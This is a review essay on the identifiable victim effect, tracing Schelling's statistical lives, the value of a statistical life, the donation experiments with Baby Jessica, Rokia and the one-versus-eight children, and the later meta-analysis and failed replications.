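# The identifiable victim effect, from Schelling's statistical lives to the victims of an AI catastrophe

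## 1968 to 1997: Schelling's distinction and the first test of its causes

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a specific, identified victim more than unidentified or statistical victims. A child trapped in a well attracts far more money and rescue workers than a forecast of child deaths does. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) connects the effect with the habit of putting treatment ahead of prevention. The effect may also influence how people think about an AI catastrophe, whose victims nobody can yet name.

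The idea goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling and his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, traces the title to a short story by Flannery O'Connor. Schelling asked his readers to picture a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. If the public hears about her, he wrote, "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". He then imagined a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths. He expected that "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks" in response. The operation would give the girl a few more months at most, while the tax might save the lives of several people whom nobody can identify.

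### What the essay was for

Later writers mostly remember the girl, but Schelling put her aside. He thought the worth of a known person's life was a moral question too "awesome" for an economist, and he wanted to answer the smaller question of what it is worth to make death less frequent. His unit was the statistical life, meaning one expected death among many people who each bear a small risk, where nobody knows who will die. He thought the valuation that should count was that of the people who may die.

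Banzhaf (2013) reconstructs the military history of that question in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*. In 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a think tank, to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts modeled more than 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers. In 1950 they recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them as decoys. Losses would be high, but the model gave the lives of the crews zero weight. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Ten years later, RAND's economists were still worrying about how to compare lives with dollars.

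Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, took up the problem in a 1963 dissertation that Schelling helped to supervise. He tried to infer the value of a life from existing Air Force practices. An ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber would cost an estimated $80 million to design and would save between one and three lives a year. Allowing for overruns and upkeep, Carlson calculated that the minimum value the Air Force placed on a pilot's life was between $1.17 million and $9 million. He also noted that pilots accepted an extra yearly risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000 for $2,280 in additional pay. He did not divide the pay by the risk, which would have given a value per life of $491,000 to $983,000. Banzhaf reads the omission as a sign that economists had not yet connected public agencies' trade-offs between money and lives with individuals' trade-offs between money and risk.

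Schelling argued that if public safety should be valued at whatever it is worth to the people it protects, then their choices about small risks are the right evidence. Economists can find those choices in market prices or in surveys, and use them to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

In a city of a million people, cleaner air that lowers each resident's risk of premature death by 1 in 500,000 would prevent two deaths in expectation. If each resident would pay $20 for it, the city would pay $20 million in total, or $10 million per statistical life. This figure applies only to small changes in risk and is not a price that anyone has put on their own life, since a resident who would pay $20 to remove a tiny risk would hardly agree to die for $10 million.

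Government agencies around the world now use such figures when they weigh road safety or air pollution rules. The method does not apply to the girl with brown hair, and Schelling's remark about her went without supporting data for almost thirty years.

### Four candidate causes

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the first systematic test in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*. They opened with what has become the standard example. In late 1987 Jessica McClure, eighteen months old, spent 58 hours stuck in a well in Texas. "Baby Jessica" received more than $700,000 in donations, and a television film followed. The same money, spent on preventive health care for children, could have saved many lives. The example is odd in that the donations arrived in the months after the rescue, when they could no longer affect whether she lived.

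A case like this differs from a statistical one in several ways at once, and Jenni and Loewenstein singled out four of them.

One possible cause of the effect is vividness. Newspapers and television show the victim's face, weeping parents and live pictures of the rescue. Schelling wrote that "the more we know, the more we care", and charities act on the same belief when they print a child's photograph on an appeal.

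*Certainty.* An identified victim will usually die unless somebody acts, whereas a statistical death is a matter of probability. Psychologists had already found that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain and that they gamble to avoid sure losses. Most people would rather take an even chance of losing $100 or nothing than lose $50 for sure. If people treat deaths the way they treat losses of money, ten certain deaths will seem worse to them than a gamble with ten expected deaths.

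*The share of the reference group that can be saved.* The reference group is the set of people the victims are compared against. The 120 or so people likely to die in air crashes this year are a tiny share of the millions who fly. Once a plane with 120 passengers has gone down, they are 120 out of 120. An identified victim is in effect a reference group of one, all of whom will die without help. On this account, identified and statistical victims are two ends of a continuum. The account also fits a finding from research on the value of life: people will pay more than ten times as much to escape a 10% chance of death as to escape a 1% chance, so each life counts for more when the risk is concentrated.

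*Ex post evaluation.* People usually make decisions about identified victims ex post, after the event that determines who is harmed, and about statistical victims ex ante, before it. After the event, they focus on blame and responsibility instead of costs and benefits. Jenni and Loewenstein suspected that, once the other three differences were removed, this one might simply be the identifiable victim effect itself.

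Separating the four factors is difficult because some of them imply others. A victim who is certain to die makes up 100% of their own reference group. The reverse does not hold, since a whole population may be susceptible to a disease that rarely kills. An experiment that tested every combination of the four would therefore include impossible combinations. But no two of the factors always occur together, so researchers could write a separate pair of scenarios for each factor and try to hold the rest constant.

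### Study 1

The first study had 127 participants, including 70 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates and 30 visitors to a shopping mall near Boston. Of these, 86 rated scenarios one at a time, in mixed order, on a five-point scale of how much government attention the risk deserved. The other 41 saw the two versions of a scenario side by side and chose the more important one, with "equally important" as an option. They could easily see that both versions involved the same number of lives. People would presumably stand by a preference that survives this comparison, while one that appears only in the separate ratings looks more like a gut reaction.

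In the vividness pair, a traffic accident had injured either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. In the certainty pair, about 1,000 people had bought yogurt. Either ten containers held a deadly contaminant, so exactly ten people would die without an antidote, or each buyer had a 1% chance of a fatal allergy, so ten deaths were the best estimate. In the reference group pair, a road safety programme would save either 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads each year or all 25 people who die at one highway interchange. In the last pair, a toxic pesticide either had already reached somebody whom rescuers had to find or was about to.

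| Factor, with the version expected to matter more | Rated singly: as predicted / opposite / equal | Compared directly: as predicted / opposite / equal |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness (the secretary) | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Certainty (exactly ten deaths) | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
| Reference group (25 of 25) | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |
| Ex post (already exposed) | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |

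The most common answer to three of the four pairs was that both versions mattered equally. Only the reference group led a majority to favor one version, and it did so in both conditions. In this proportion effect, people care more about the same number of lives when those lives are a larger share of the reference group. Certainty clearly influenced the separate ratings but had no detectable effect in direct comparison. Jenni and Loewenstein took this to mean that certainty works without people intending it, but that reading is shaky because the difference between the two conditions was only marginally significant. Vividness had no effect. The ex post result went against the prediction, with twice as many people rating prevention above rescue as the reverse.

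Some of this may come from differences between the stories. A food company is easier to blame for contamination than for an allergy, and only one version of the pesticide pair had a free solution, which was not to spray the field. Jenni and Loewenstein conceded both points, and also that a programme that saves 25 out of 25 may simply look more effective or more believable than one that saves 25 out of 50,000.

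The scenario also differs from the theory in its reference group. In the theory, the group is everyone in danger, and what matters is how likely each of them is to die, whereas the scenario's group includes only the people who do die. The 25 people killed at the interchange account for all of the deaths there, but they are a small fraction of the drivers who pass through it, and no individual driver faces anything like Jessica McClure's danger. Participants may have favoured a programme because it eliminated a problem completely.

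### Study 2

The second study, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh International Airport, began with a check that the effect existed. Participants imagined running a hospital on a tight budget. In one version, a child arrives with acute lead poisoning, and the only hope is an expensive experimental treatment with a 0.1% chance of success. In the other, a community group asks for lead tests for all local children, and there is a 0.1% chance that any child will be exposed to a fatal dose. In both versions, the administrator says no and a child dies. Participants were asked how personally responsible they would feel.

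People felt more responsible for the child in the hospital. Jenni and Loewenstein subtracted each person's average across all questions from that person's ratings. On this adjusted scale, the identified child scored −1.61 and the statistical child −2.40 (p < .005). This is the paper's only direct demonstration of the identifiable victim effect. It measured imagined guilt, with no money at stake. Experiments with real donations began in 2003.

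The tests of the separate causes used better materials than before. In the test of vividness, participants read a news story about a man or woman trapped in a car park after an earthquake. The story gave no personal details, a description, or a description and a photograph. Participants then said how strongly they would support closing a nearby highway, used by 230,000 cars a day, to make the rescue slightly safer. The descriptions covered eight different victims, with ages and jobs drawn at random to match the US population, so that one unusually likeable or unlikeable person would not skew the results. Support was highest for the victim with no description (1.12, against 0.61 with a description and 1.03 with a description and a photograph), but the differences were not significant. It also made no difference whether the yearly number of children suffocated by plastic wrapping ranged narrowly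 or widely around 100, or whether a hiker had already reached a poisoned spring or would get there the next day.

The remaining possible cause was the reference group. All participants in this part considered the same barriers and footbridge at the same Pittsburgh intersection, where two pedestrians had died in each of the past three years. The descriptions differed only in whether they presented the two deaths as 2 of 4 at that intersection, 2 of 112 in southwestern Pennsylvania, or 2 of 1,700 in the state. Average priority fell in the predicted order, from 0.66 to 0.19 to −0.25 (p < .06). Because the project was identical each time, this version largely addresses the concern about effectiveness, although the denominators still count deaths rather than people at risk.

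Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be "wholly attributable" to the size of the reference group, and half-seriously proposed renaming it the "percentage of reference group saved effect". Their evidence supports a weaker claim. The proportion effect was strong in one study and borderline in the other, and how well established it is today depends on later replications. The null results came from groups of 35 to 60 people who each read a single story, too few to rule out modest effects of vividness or timing. Neither study showed that the proportion effect explains the difference in felt responsibility between the two lead-poisoning cases, which differed in all four factors at once.

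### Whether the effect is an error

Philosophers were debating rescue and prevention before these experiments. Douglas MacLean wrote in 1986 that expensive rescues make no economic sense compared with what society spends on reducing risks, while Allan Gibbard held in the same volume that it is immoral to stand by when identified lives can be saved. Jenni and Loewenstein thought the answer depends partly on what causes the effect. If vividness caused it, a policy that followed the effect would let media coverage decide who gets help, which few people would defend.

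A preference for saving a large share of a group seems more defensible, and Jenni and Loewenstein's participants kept to it when they compared the options directly. The researchers still found it hard to justify, because reference groups are largely a matter of framing. If one disease kills everybody in the 10% of a population that is susceptible to it, and another kills 10% of a population in which everybody is susceptible, the death toll is the same, and it is hard to see why the first deserves more money. Anyone who wants a bigger budget can also define the group more narrowly to raise the percentage. Jenni and Loewenstein advised against using reference group size in public policy, except perhaps where geography or a sensitive demographic trait defines the group.

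They also passed on the economist Kip Viscusi's remark that if society values an identified victim above a statistical one, perhaps it values statistical victims too little, since all victims are eventually identified. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks statistical deaths are less real, but not every victim can be identified, even afterward. Żuradzki points out that after a mass vaccination there may be no fact of the matter about who would have died without it. Schelling's hospitals have a similar problem. We can name everyone who dies in them, but we may never know which of them the sales tax would have saved.

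Philosophers remain divided over whether the preference for identified victims is justified. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, reports that he first thought the preference could have no moral force but came to accept that reasonable people can differ. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson defends the preference with the example of a miner trapped by a collapse, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could fund safety measures that would lower the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Either choice saves about one life in expectation. Stefánsson argues that the rescue is still better, other things being equal, because a gain in someone's chance of survival matters more the lower that chance is to begin with.

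Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a chance of survival is its square root. Raising the trapped miner's chance from 0 to 1 adds 1. Raising another miner's chance from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 0.005, and a hundred such gains add up to 0.53, roughly half as much. The argument does not depend on the miner's name or face. It supports concern for concentrated risk, which is close to what Jenni and Loewenstein believed people were responding to. Stefánsson does not claim that people reason this way, and allows that faulty statistical thinking may often drive them.

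The choice of reference group is again a problem, however. Żuradzki (2026), in *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, applies the square-root rule to a vaccine that can go to only one of two age groups, each of a million people. In the younger group, 334,000 people will catch the virus and 0.75% of those will die; in the older group, 100,000 will catch it and 2.5% of those will die. Expected deaths are almost equal, at 2,505 and 2,500. The rule narrowly favours vaccinating the younger group if the calculation gives every member of an age group the same average risk, but narrowly favours the older group if it covers only the people who will become infected. Somebody must therefore decide whose chances to count before the rule can rank the two policies. That decision is easy with the trapped miner, because everyone knows who is in the mine.

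## 2003 to 2007: experiments with donated money

A better test than Jenni and Loewenstein's lead-poisoning scenarios would use real donations and vary only whether the victim is identified. This is difficult because identifying someone also conveys information about them. Even a first name usually reveals a person's sex, and a photograph reveals much more. Donors who give more may be responding to a sweet-looking little girl, and might have cared less about a particular middle-aged man.

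Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by varying only whether the recipient was determined. Statistical victims are undetermined. A victim is determined once a draw or a decision has picked them out, even if the helper knows nothing about them.

### Before or after the draw

The first experiment adapted the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. Students at Carnegie Mellon each received $10 in paper tokens and a number from 1 to 10. They then drew cards marked KEEP or LOSE. The losers gave back their tokens, and each keeper could share $10 with one loser. Keepers drew their loser's number from a bag, in some sessions before deciding how much to give and in others afterwards. Nobody learned who had which number, so a keeper who had already drawn knew no more about the recipient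 than one who had not.

The order still affected how much people gave. In this experiment with 76 students, determined recipients received $3.42 on average and undetermined ones received $2.12 (p = .02). About the same share of keepers gave something in both conditions, but 46% gave at least half of their money when they had already drawn the number, compared with 19% when they had not.

Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea at Pittsburgh's airport and shopping centers, where they paid 234 people $5 to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person also received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes with families in need. It described four unnamed families on the waiting list, including a single mother of four with a leaky roof and birds in the attic. Half of the letters stated that the charity had already decided which family needed the next house most, and the other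 half stated that it would decide. Neither version revealed which family it was. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. This time the wording also affected whether people gave at all (69.5% against 56.9%). Both differences were only just significant, at p = .05.

The proportion effect cannot explain these results, because the recipient was one person or one family from the same small group in both conditions. To test whether donors trusted a charity more when it had already chosen a family, or pictured that family as needier, Small and Loewenstein surveyed another 42 students, half of whom read each letter. They found no difference on either question, though so small a survey could have detected only a large one. The students also reported no more sympathy for the family that had already been chosen, and felt no more responsible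 for it. Small and Loewenstein suspected that determined victims are easier to imagine and so arouse stronger feelings, but acknowledged that they had no evidence for this. They also suggested that a settled fact may give people a clearer reason to act.

The result gave new support to the idea of ex post evaluation, for which Jenni and Loewenstein had found none. With real money at stake, donations depended on whether the family had already been chosen. But the comparison is much narrower than Schelling's, because the undetermined family was one of four real families, one of which was certain to get a house. A donor to Schelling's hospitals would pay to prevent deaths that might never happen, among people nobody could list.

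### One child or eight

In two 2005 papers, *The "Identified Victim" Effect* and *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov asked Israeli students to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, in both cases. Some students read only that the children's lives were in danger, while others also saw names, ages and a photograph. In the version with real money, 153 students could give from the 20 shekels they had just earned. The single child received 10.71 shekels on average when identified and 6.59 when not. Identification did not increase donations to the group, which received 5.03 shekels with names and faces and 8.17 without. In other versions, students reported more distress over the single identified child, but no more sympathy and compassion. Students who saw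 both options and had to choose between one child and seven others gave more to the seven. A much larger replication of the first paper, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, later failed to find the preference for a single identified child.

Kogut and Ritov used the term "singularity effect" for the tendency to give more to one victim than to a group with the same need. This effect depends on the number of victims, whereas the identifiable victim effect depends on whether their identities are known. The two are easy to confuse because cases like Jessica McClure's involve one victim whose identity is known.

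The psychologist Paul Slovic saw the singularity effect as the start of a larger failure, the world's indifference to genocide. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007), he borrowed the term psychic numbing from Robert Lifton, who had coined it in 1967 for the loss of feeling that allowed rescue workers to function after the bombing of Hiroshima. Numbing can be described as a curve on which concern keeps rising with the number of lives at risk, but more and more slowly, so that saving 88 lives feels hardly better than saving 87. Slovic thought that this could not account for apathy toward mass murder, because concern would still be strong at the first death and would never fall. He proposed that feeling may instead peak at a single victim, begin to decline at two and eventually collapse.

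In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) use that term for this decline in both feeling and giving as the number of people in need grows. They tested the step from one child to two on Swedish students, who could donate from 70 kronor they had earned. The average gift was 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two children together, a difference that is significant only in a one-sided test. The gap was much wider when the donations were hypothetical (37.7 against 26.3). In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) found a preference for one victim among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants.

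### Rokia and the statistics

One of the children in the Swedish study was Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, whose photograph and story came from earlier experiments reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Those experiments tested whether people would treat victims more consistently if they learned about the identifiable victim effect or thought harder before giving. All four studies used much the same procedure. Researchers approached people at a university in Pennsylvania and paid them five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology. Participants then read an appeal from Save the Children and returned it in a sealed envelope, with as much of the $5 as they wished to give.

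One appeal showed Rokia's picture, described her as desperately poor and at risk of severe hunger or even starvation, and promised that a gift would change her life for the better. The other consisted of statistics: more than three million children short of food in Malawi, three million hungry people in Zambia, four million Angolans driven from their homes and more than eleven million Ethiopians in need of food aid.

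| Study | Condition | Average gift for Rokia | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (121 people) | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 3 (159 people) | One appeal alone | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | Rokia together with the statistics | $1.43 | – |
| 4 (165 people) | After questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 4 | After calculations | $1.19 | $1.54 |

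In Study 1, half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. It contrasted Baby Jessica's $700,000 with the thousands of children who die in car accidents. Without the lesson, Rokia attracted more than twice as much money as the statistics. With the lesson, her advantage almost vanished, entirely because people gave less to her. Across both appeals, the average gift fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

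Participants in Study 1 may have read "more strongly" as "too strongly" and given Rokia less to please the researchers. Study 2 therefore gave all 99 participants a lesson, but half of them read instead that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and the average gift in all four groups was between $1.00 and $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that a wish to please could not explain Study 1. Study 2 does not quite establish that, because both wordings drew attention to the same inconsistency, and the easiest way for participants to look consistent was to give less to Rokia.

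Study 3 dropped the lesson and put the statistics next to Rokia's story. Even with the added information, gifts fell to $1.43, which was not significantly above the $1.14 for the statistics alone. The researchers conceded that this might have little to do with how people think, because the proportion effect can also make a few dollars seem trivial when more than twenty million people are in view.

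To get around that, Study 4 changed people's state of mind instead of the appeals. Before reading an appeal, some participants worked through problems such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others answered questions such as what they feel when they hear the word "baby". Those who had calculated gave Rokia about half as much as those who had described their feelings. The type of question hardly affected how much people gave when the appeal used statistics.

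The paper reports the drop in gifts to Rokia as significant at p < .01, but the test statistic printed beside it, 3.49, is the one for the prime's effect across both appeals, where p was .063. The averages imply a statistic of about 8, which fits p < .01, so 3.49 is probably a misprint and the result stands.

### Sympathy and deliberation

Small and colleagues explained these results with a dual-process theory, in which people have a fast, emotional mode of thought and a slower, deliberate one. A specific person like Rokia engages the emotional mode and arouses sympathy, which deliberation can then weaken or override. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," they wrote. Statistics arouse little sympathy, so deliberation has little to reduce, and it does not create any.

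In their view, "the bias is simply that people care inconsistently." They did not claim that people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones, because no calculation tells a person how much to give to a stranger. By that standard the lesson worked, since both appeals brought in about the same amount afterwards, but less money reached people in need. They also suggested that the preference for identified victims might be a "second best" arrangement. Without children like Jessica McClure, people might have given less to anyone, which may be why charities put a single child on the poster.

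The charge of inconsistency needs some care, because each participant in Study 1 saw only one appeal. The inconsistency is between groups, and no individual treated Rokia and the millions differently. Roughly equal gifts also don't show equal concern for each life when $1.36 goes to one girl and $1.26 to a crisis that affects more than twenty million people.

The comparison between the appeals is also much less controlled than the one in the 2003 experiments. Rokia had a photograph and a story, she was one person instead of millions, and a donation could reach everyone her appeal was meant to help. Her appeal also described what a donation would achieve, while the statistics described only a need. Slovic adds that gifts in her conditions were earmarked for her, whereas gifts in response to the statistics were not. Any of these differences could have produced the gap between $2.83 and $1.17.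 The experiment shows that one type of appeal raised more money than another, which may be all charities need to know, but it cannot show that identification was the reason.

The evidence on feelings is weaker still. After deciding on a gift, participants in Study 1 rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, how much moral responsibility they felt to help and how appropriate it was to give. If Rokia raised more money because she aroused more sympathy, these ratings should have been higher for her, and the lesson should have lowered them. Neither difference was significant. Small and colleagues instead cited the correlation between feelings and gifts, which was .55 for Rokia without the lesson and between .33 and .39 in the other three groups. With about 30 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. They allowed that the feelings may have persisted while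 people relied on them less. That is reasonable, but it differs from the paper's conclusion that sympathy itself diminishes when people deliberate.

Every group in Study 4 answered questions before reading the appeal, so the results cannot show whether calculating made people less generous to Rokia or thinking about feelings made them more generous. Gifts to her in the plain conditions of Studies 1 and 3 were at least as high as those after the feeling questions, which suggests that calculating reduced giving, although this compares different people on different occasions.

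The groups were also small, at about 25 to 53 people each, which matters most for the claim that deliberation doesn't increase giving to statistical victims. In Study 1, the lesson raised the average gift to statistical victims by nine cents, from $1.17 to $1.26. But individual gifts varied so much that the data were also compatible with a true rise of 90 cents, which would have been large. FORRT's replication atlas, which tracks attempts to repeat published studies, lists one later replication of the paper, which failed.

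In *Thinking, good and bad?* (2022), Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues ran a test with the control group that Study 4 lacked. They asked 245 students in Israel how much of a possible 100-shekel raffle prize they would give to one child with cancer or to eight. The control group decided without further instructions. The other students first read that they should "rely on rational considerations only", or rated how much factors such as empathy and the number of children ought to count. Deliberation lowered the average pledge to the single child from 65 to 47 shekels. The pledge to the eight children rose from 39 to 52, though not significantly (p = .076). In a Swedish sample of 655 people, deliberation again removed the preference for the single child. Moche and colleagues concluded that deliberation reduces the overall willingness to help, but the Israeli pledges do not support this, because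 the gain to the group largely offset the loss to the single child.

Broader research on altruism gives little reason to think that deliberation makes people selfish. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020), in *Altruism, fast and slow?*, combined 22 experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that pushing people toward intuition and away from deliberation had almost no effect on altruism on average. They noted that this average could hide opposite effects in different settings. Deliberation might therefore still reduce giving to victims like Rokia, who arouse strong feelings at first sight, even if it doesn't reduce altruism in general.

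## 2016 to 2026: the meta-analysis and the replications

A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons between appeals with identified victims and appeals with anonymous or statistical ones. The comparisons came from 13 articles or, by a later count in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, from 22 experiments. Identification increased helping, but the average correlation was only r = .05, with a 95% confidence interval from .003 to .10.

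A correlation of .05 means the type of appeal accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people gave, since .05 squared is .0025. Identified victims received about a tenth of a standard deviation more than statistical victims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly 1,550 participants in each, and the groups in the Rokia experiments were far smaller.

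### What the average contains

The average combines different situations. Thirty-three of the 41 comparisons identified a single person, and their average effect was r = .10. The other eight identified a whole group, which if anything reduced helping (r = −.09). Of the fifteen study characteristics, only the number of identified victims made a clearly significant difference. The data also include conditions meant to suppress the effect, such as one in which Small and colleagues first taught people about it. The overall average may therefore understate what a charity can expect from a good photograph and story.

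The meta-analysis described the effect as most reliable for a single photographed child in poverty who bears little blame, in an appeal that asks for money. The evidence for every part of this profile except "single" is weak. Studies with a photograph averaged a significant effect of .07, and those without one averaged a nonsignificant .01. But the difference was not significant (p = .47), so the data do not show that photographs matter. When studies are sorted by fifteen characteristics, some subgroups will reach significance by chance.

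Identification also had a larger effect when the alternative was one anonymous victim (r = .13) than when it was a group of anonymous victims (r = .01), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This is awkward for the popular version of the effect, because the comparison that made it famous, between one known child and a mass of statistics, belongs to the second category. But that category probably also includes the studies that identified whole groups, which would lower its average.

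The largest study in the set had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004. It is almost certainly part of a field experiment reported in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014). In that experiment, a charity sent letters to 25,797 past donors, some about one identifiable victim and others about a statistical victim. The letter about the identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations. The meta-analysis's overall estimate could still be .05 because it came from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and gives a very large study much less extra weight than its size would suggest.

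### Correcting for publication bias

Publication bias distorts a literature when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Suppose twenty teams each run a small experiment on an effect that does not exist. One of them will probably get a significant result by chance, and if only that team publishes, all the published evidence will support the effect. Small studies cause most of this bias, because they need a large difference to reach significance, so their significant results exaggerate the effect.

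The meta-analysis checked for this with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its precision. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side will look empty. The plot showed no serious asymmetry, and the meta-analysis concluded there was little cause for concern.

Maier, Wong and Feldman reached a different conclusion from the same data. They didn't settle in advance whether the effect or the bias existed, and instead averaged over models that took different positions on both questions. The procedure works roughly as follows:

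1. Set up models for each combination: an effect or no effect, with or without publication bias. Give each a starting probability.
2. Calculate how well each model predicts the published results. A model with bias but no effect, for example, predicts a surplus of small studies that only just reach significance.
3. Raise the probability of the models that predicted well and lower that of the others.
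4. Average the models' estimates of the effect, weighted by these new probabilities. A model without an effect contributes an estimate of zero.

There was moderate evidence of publication bias, and the average effect was r = .002, with an interval from 0 to .004. The Bayes factor was 14.93 in favor of no effect, meaning the published results were about fifteen times as probable under the models without an effect as under the models with one. Someone who started with even odds should end up about 94% confident that the average effect is zero.

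This applies to the average, and the reanalysis includes the same mixture described above, with the identified groups and the lesson conditions. The interval is narrower than the data alone would justify, because the models without an effect all contribute exactly zero. An effect could still exist for single victims in favorable circumstances, but the significant average from 2016 is no longer good evidence for it.

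### Repeating the classic experiments

Maier and colleagues also repeated Studies 1 and 3 of the 2007 paper by Small and colleagues, with hypothetical donations in place of the five one-dollar bills. The appeal about Rokia drew no larger donations than the statistics did. The effect size, partial eta squared, was .000, with an interval from .000 to .003. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the experiment, so the type of appeal explained at most about 0.3% of the differences between people. The interval excludes anything close to the original result, but it just includes the average effect from the 2016 meta-analysis, which corresponds to 0.25%.

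Rokia's appeal differed from the statistical one in much more than identifying a victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) tried to remove the other differences in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. They gave 1,085 Americans the same story, except that half of the appeals named Rokia and the others referred to "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each version came with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. On average, participants said they would donate $7.89 of a $50 raffle prize if they won it. It made no difference whether they had read about one girl or many (p = .96), or which picture, if any, they had seen.

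An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 924 people, used an appeal for poor mothers in either Kenya or the United States. The appeal described one woman, five women, millions of women, or one woman together with the statistics. Pledges again did not differ significantly. Hart and colleagues acknowledged that their samples could reliably detect only effects of about .11 or larger, twice the average effect in the 2016 meta-analysis. Their results suggest that the original gap came from the differences they removed, but they also had participants pledge money from a prize they might never win instead of giving cash they already had.

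The other major replication, by Majumder, Tai, Ziano and Feldman (2024), tested Kogut and Ritov's claim that identification helps a single child but not a group. Majumder and colleagues repeated the original paper's second study, which had a little over a hundred Israeli students. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants read about one sick child or eight, either anonymous or identified by name, age and photograph. They then imagined they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give.

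When the researchers compared the same four conditions as in the original study, neither identification, the number of children, nor their combination affected giving. The combination had explained about 6% of the variation in the original study, but only 0.1% in the replication's full design, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Distress and sympathy showed the same pattern, so there was no sign of the emotional reaction that was supposed to drive the effect.

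The replication had some weaknesses. The original participants could name any amount, but those in the replication could offer at most $5, and in one condition about 36% of them did. Such a ceiling can hide differences between generous people. The researchers had also slightly distorted the photographs. Yet in conditions added for the replication, participants showed a preference for compatriots on the same $5 scale, offering Russian children about a quarter of a standard deviation less than American ones. An identification effect of the size originally reported should have been visible too.

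### Hypothetical money and other defences

Both of these replications used imaginary gifts and Americans recruited online, and Gilad Feldman of the University of Hong Kong is an author of both. Defenders of the effect can object that people may be equally generous to everyone when generosity is free. This is a serious objection to the replication of Rokia's study, whose original participants gave up cash. It is a weaker objection to Majumder and colleagues' replication, because the study they repeated also used imaginary gifts. Kogut and Ritov later ran a version with real money, and a large replication of that one might still succeed.

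Other laboratories have had similar results, so the involvement of a single laboratory explains little. One of these other groups includes Daniel Västfjäll, who worked with Slovic on compassion fade. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports four experiments on identification, with 5,310 people in the analyses of giving. In three of them, the researchers asked for Christmas presents for 20 poor kindergarten children, and in the fourth, for money to treat 20 children with cancer. The identified versions added a photograph of one child, and in some cases her story.

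| Appeal | People | Average pledge with no identified child | With a photograph | With a photograph and story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents, first experiment | 984 | $72.64 | $64.20 | – |
| Presents, second experiment | 1,194 | $78.97 | $65.43 | $97.52 |
| Cancer treatment | 1,632 | $70.70 | – | $55.51 |

Only the last row shows a significant difference, and it is in the opposite direction to the predicted effect. The materials had produced the expected effect in earlier research, but the story was a letter from the parents of a girl who had already died. Donors may have felt their money came too late, though people still gave to Jessica McClure after her rescue.

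In the remaining experiment, with 1,500 people, Moche and colleagues tried to produce the effect by having participants who saw the child vividly imagine her on Christmas Day without the present she had hoped for. Average distress rose from 3.88 to as much as 4.89 on a seven-point scale, but pledges did not change significantly. This is a problem for the theory that identified victims receive more because they arouse stronger feelings. Participants who rated their emotions before deciding how much to give pledged $59.53 on average, compared with $46.18 for those who decided first, whether or not they had seen a particular child.

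These gifts were also hypothetical, and they went to all 20 children. The experiments therefore test how people respond to the child on the poster, who represents a larger group, and not to a victim like Schelling's girl, who would receive the money herself.

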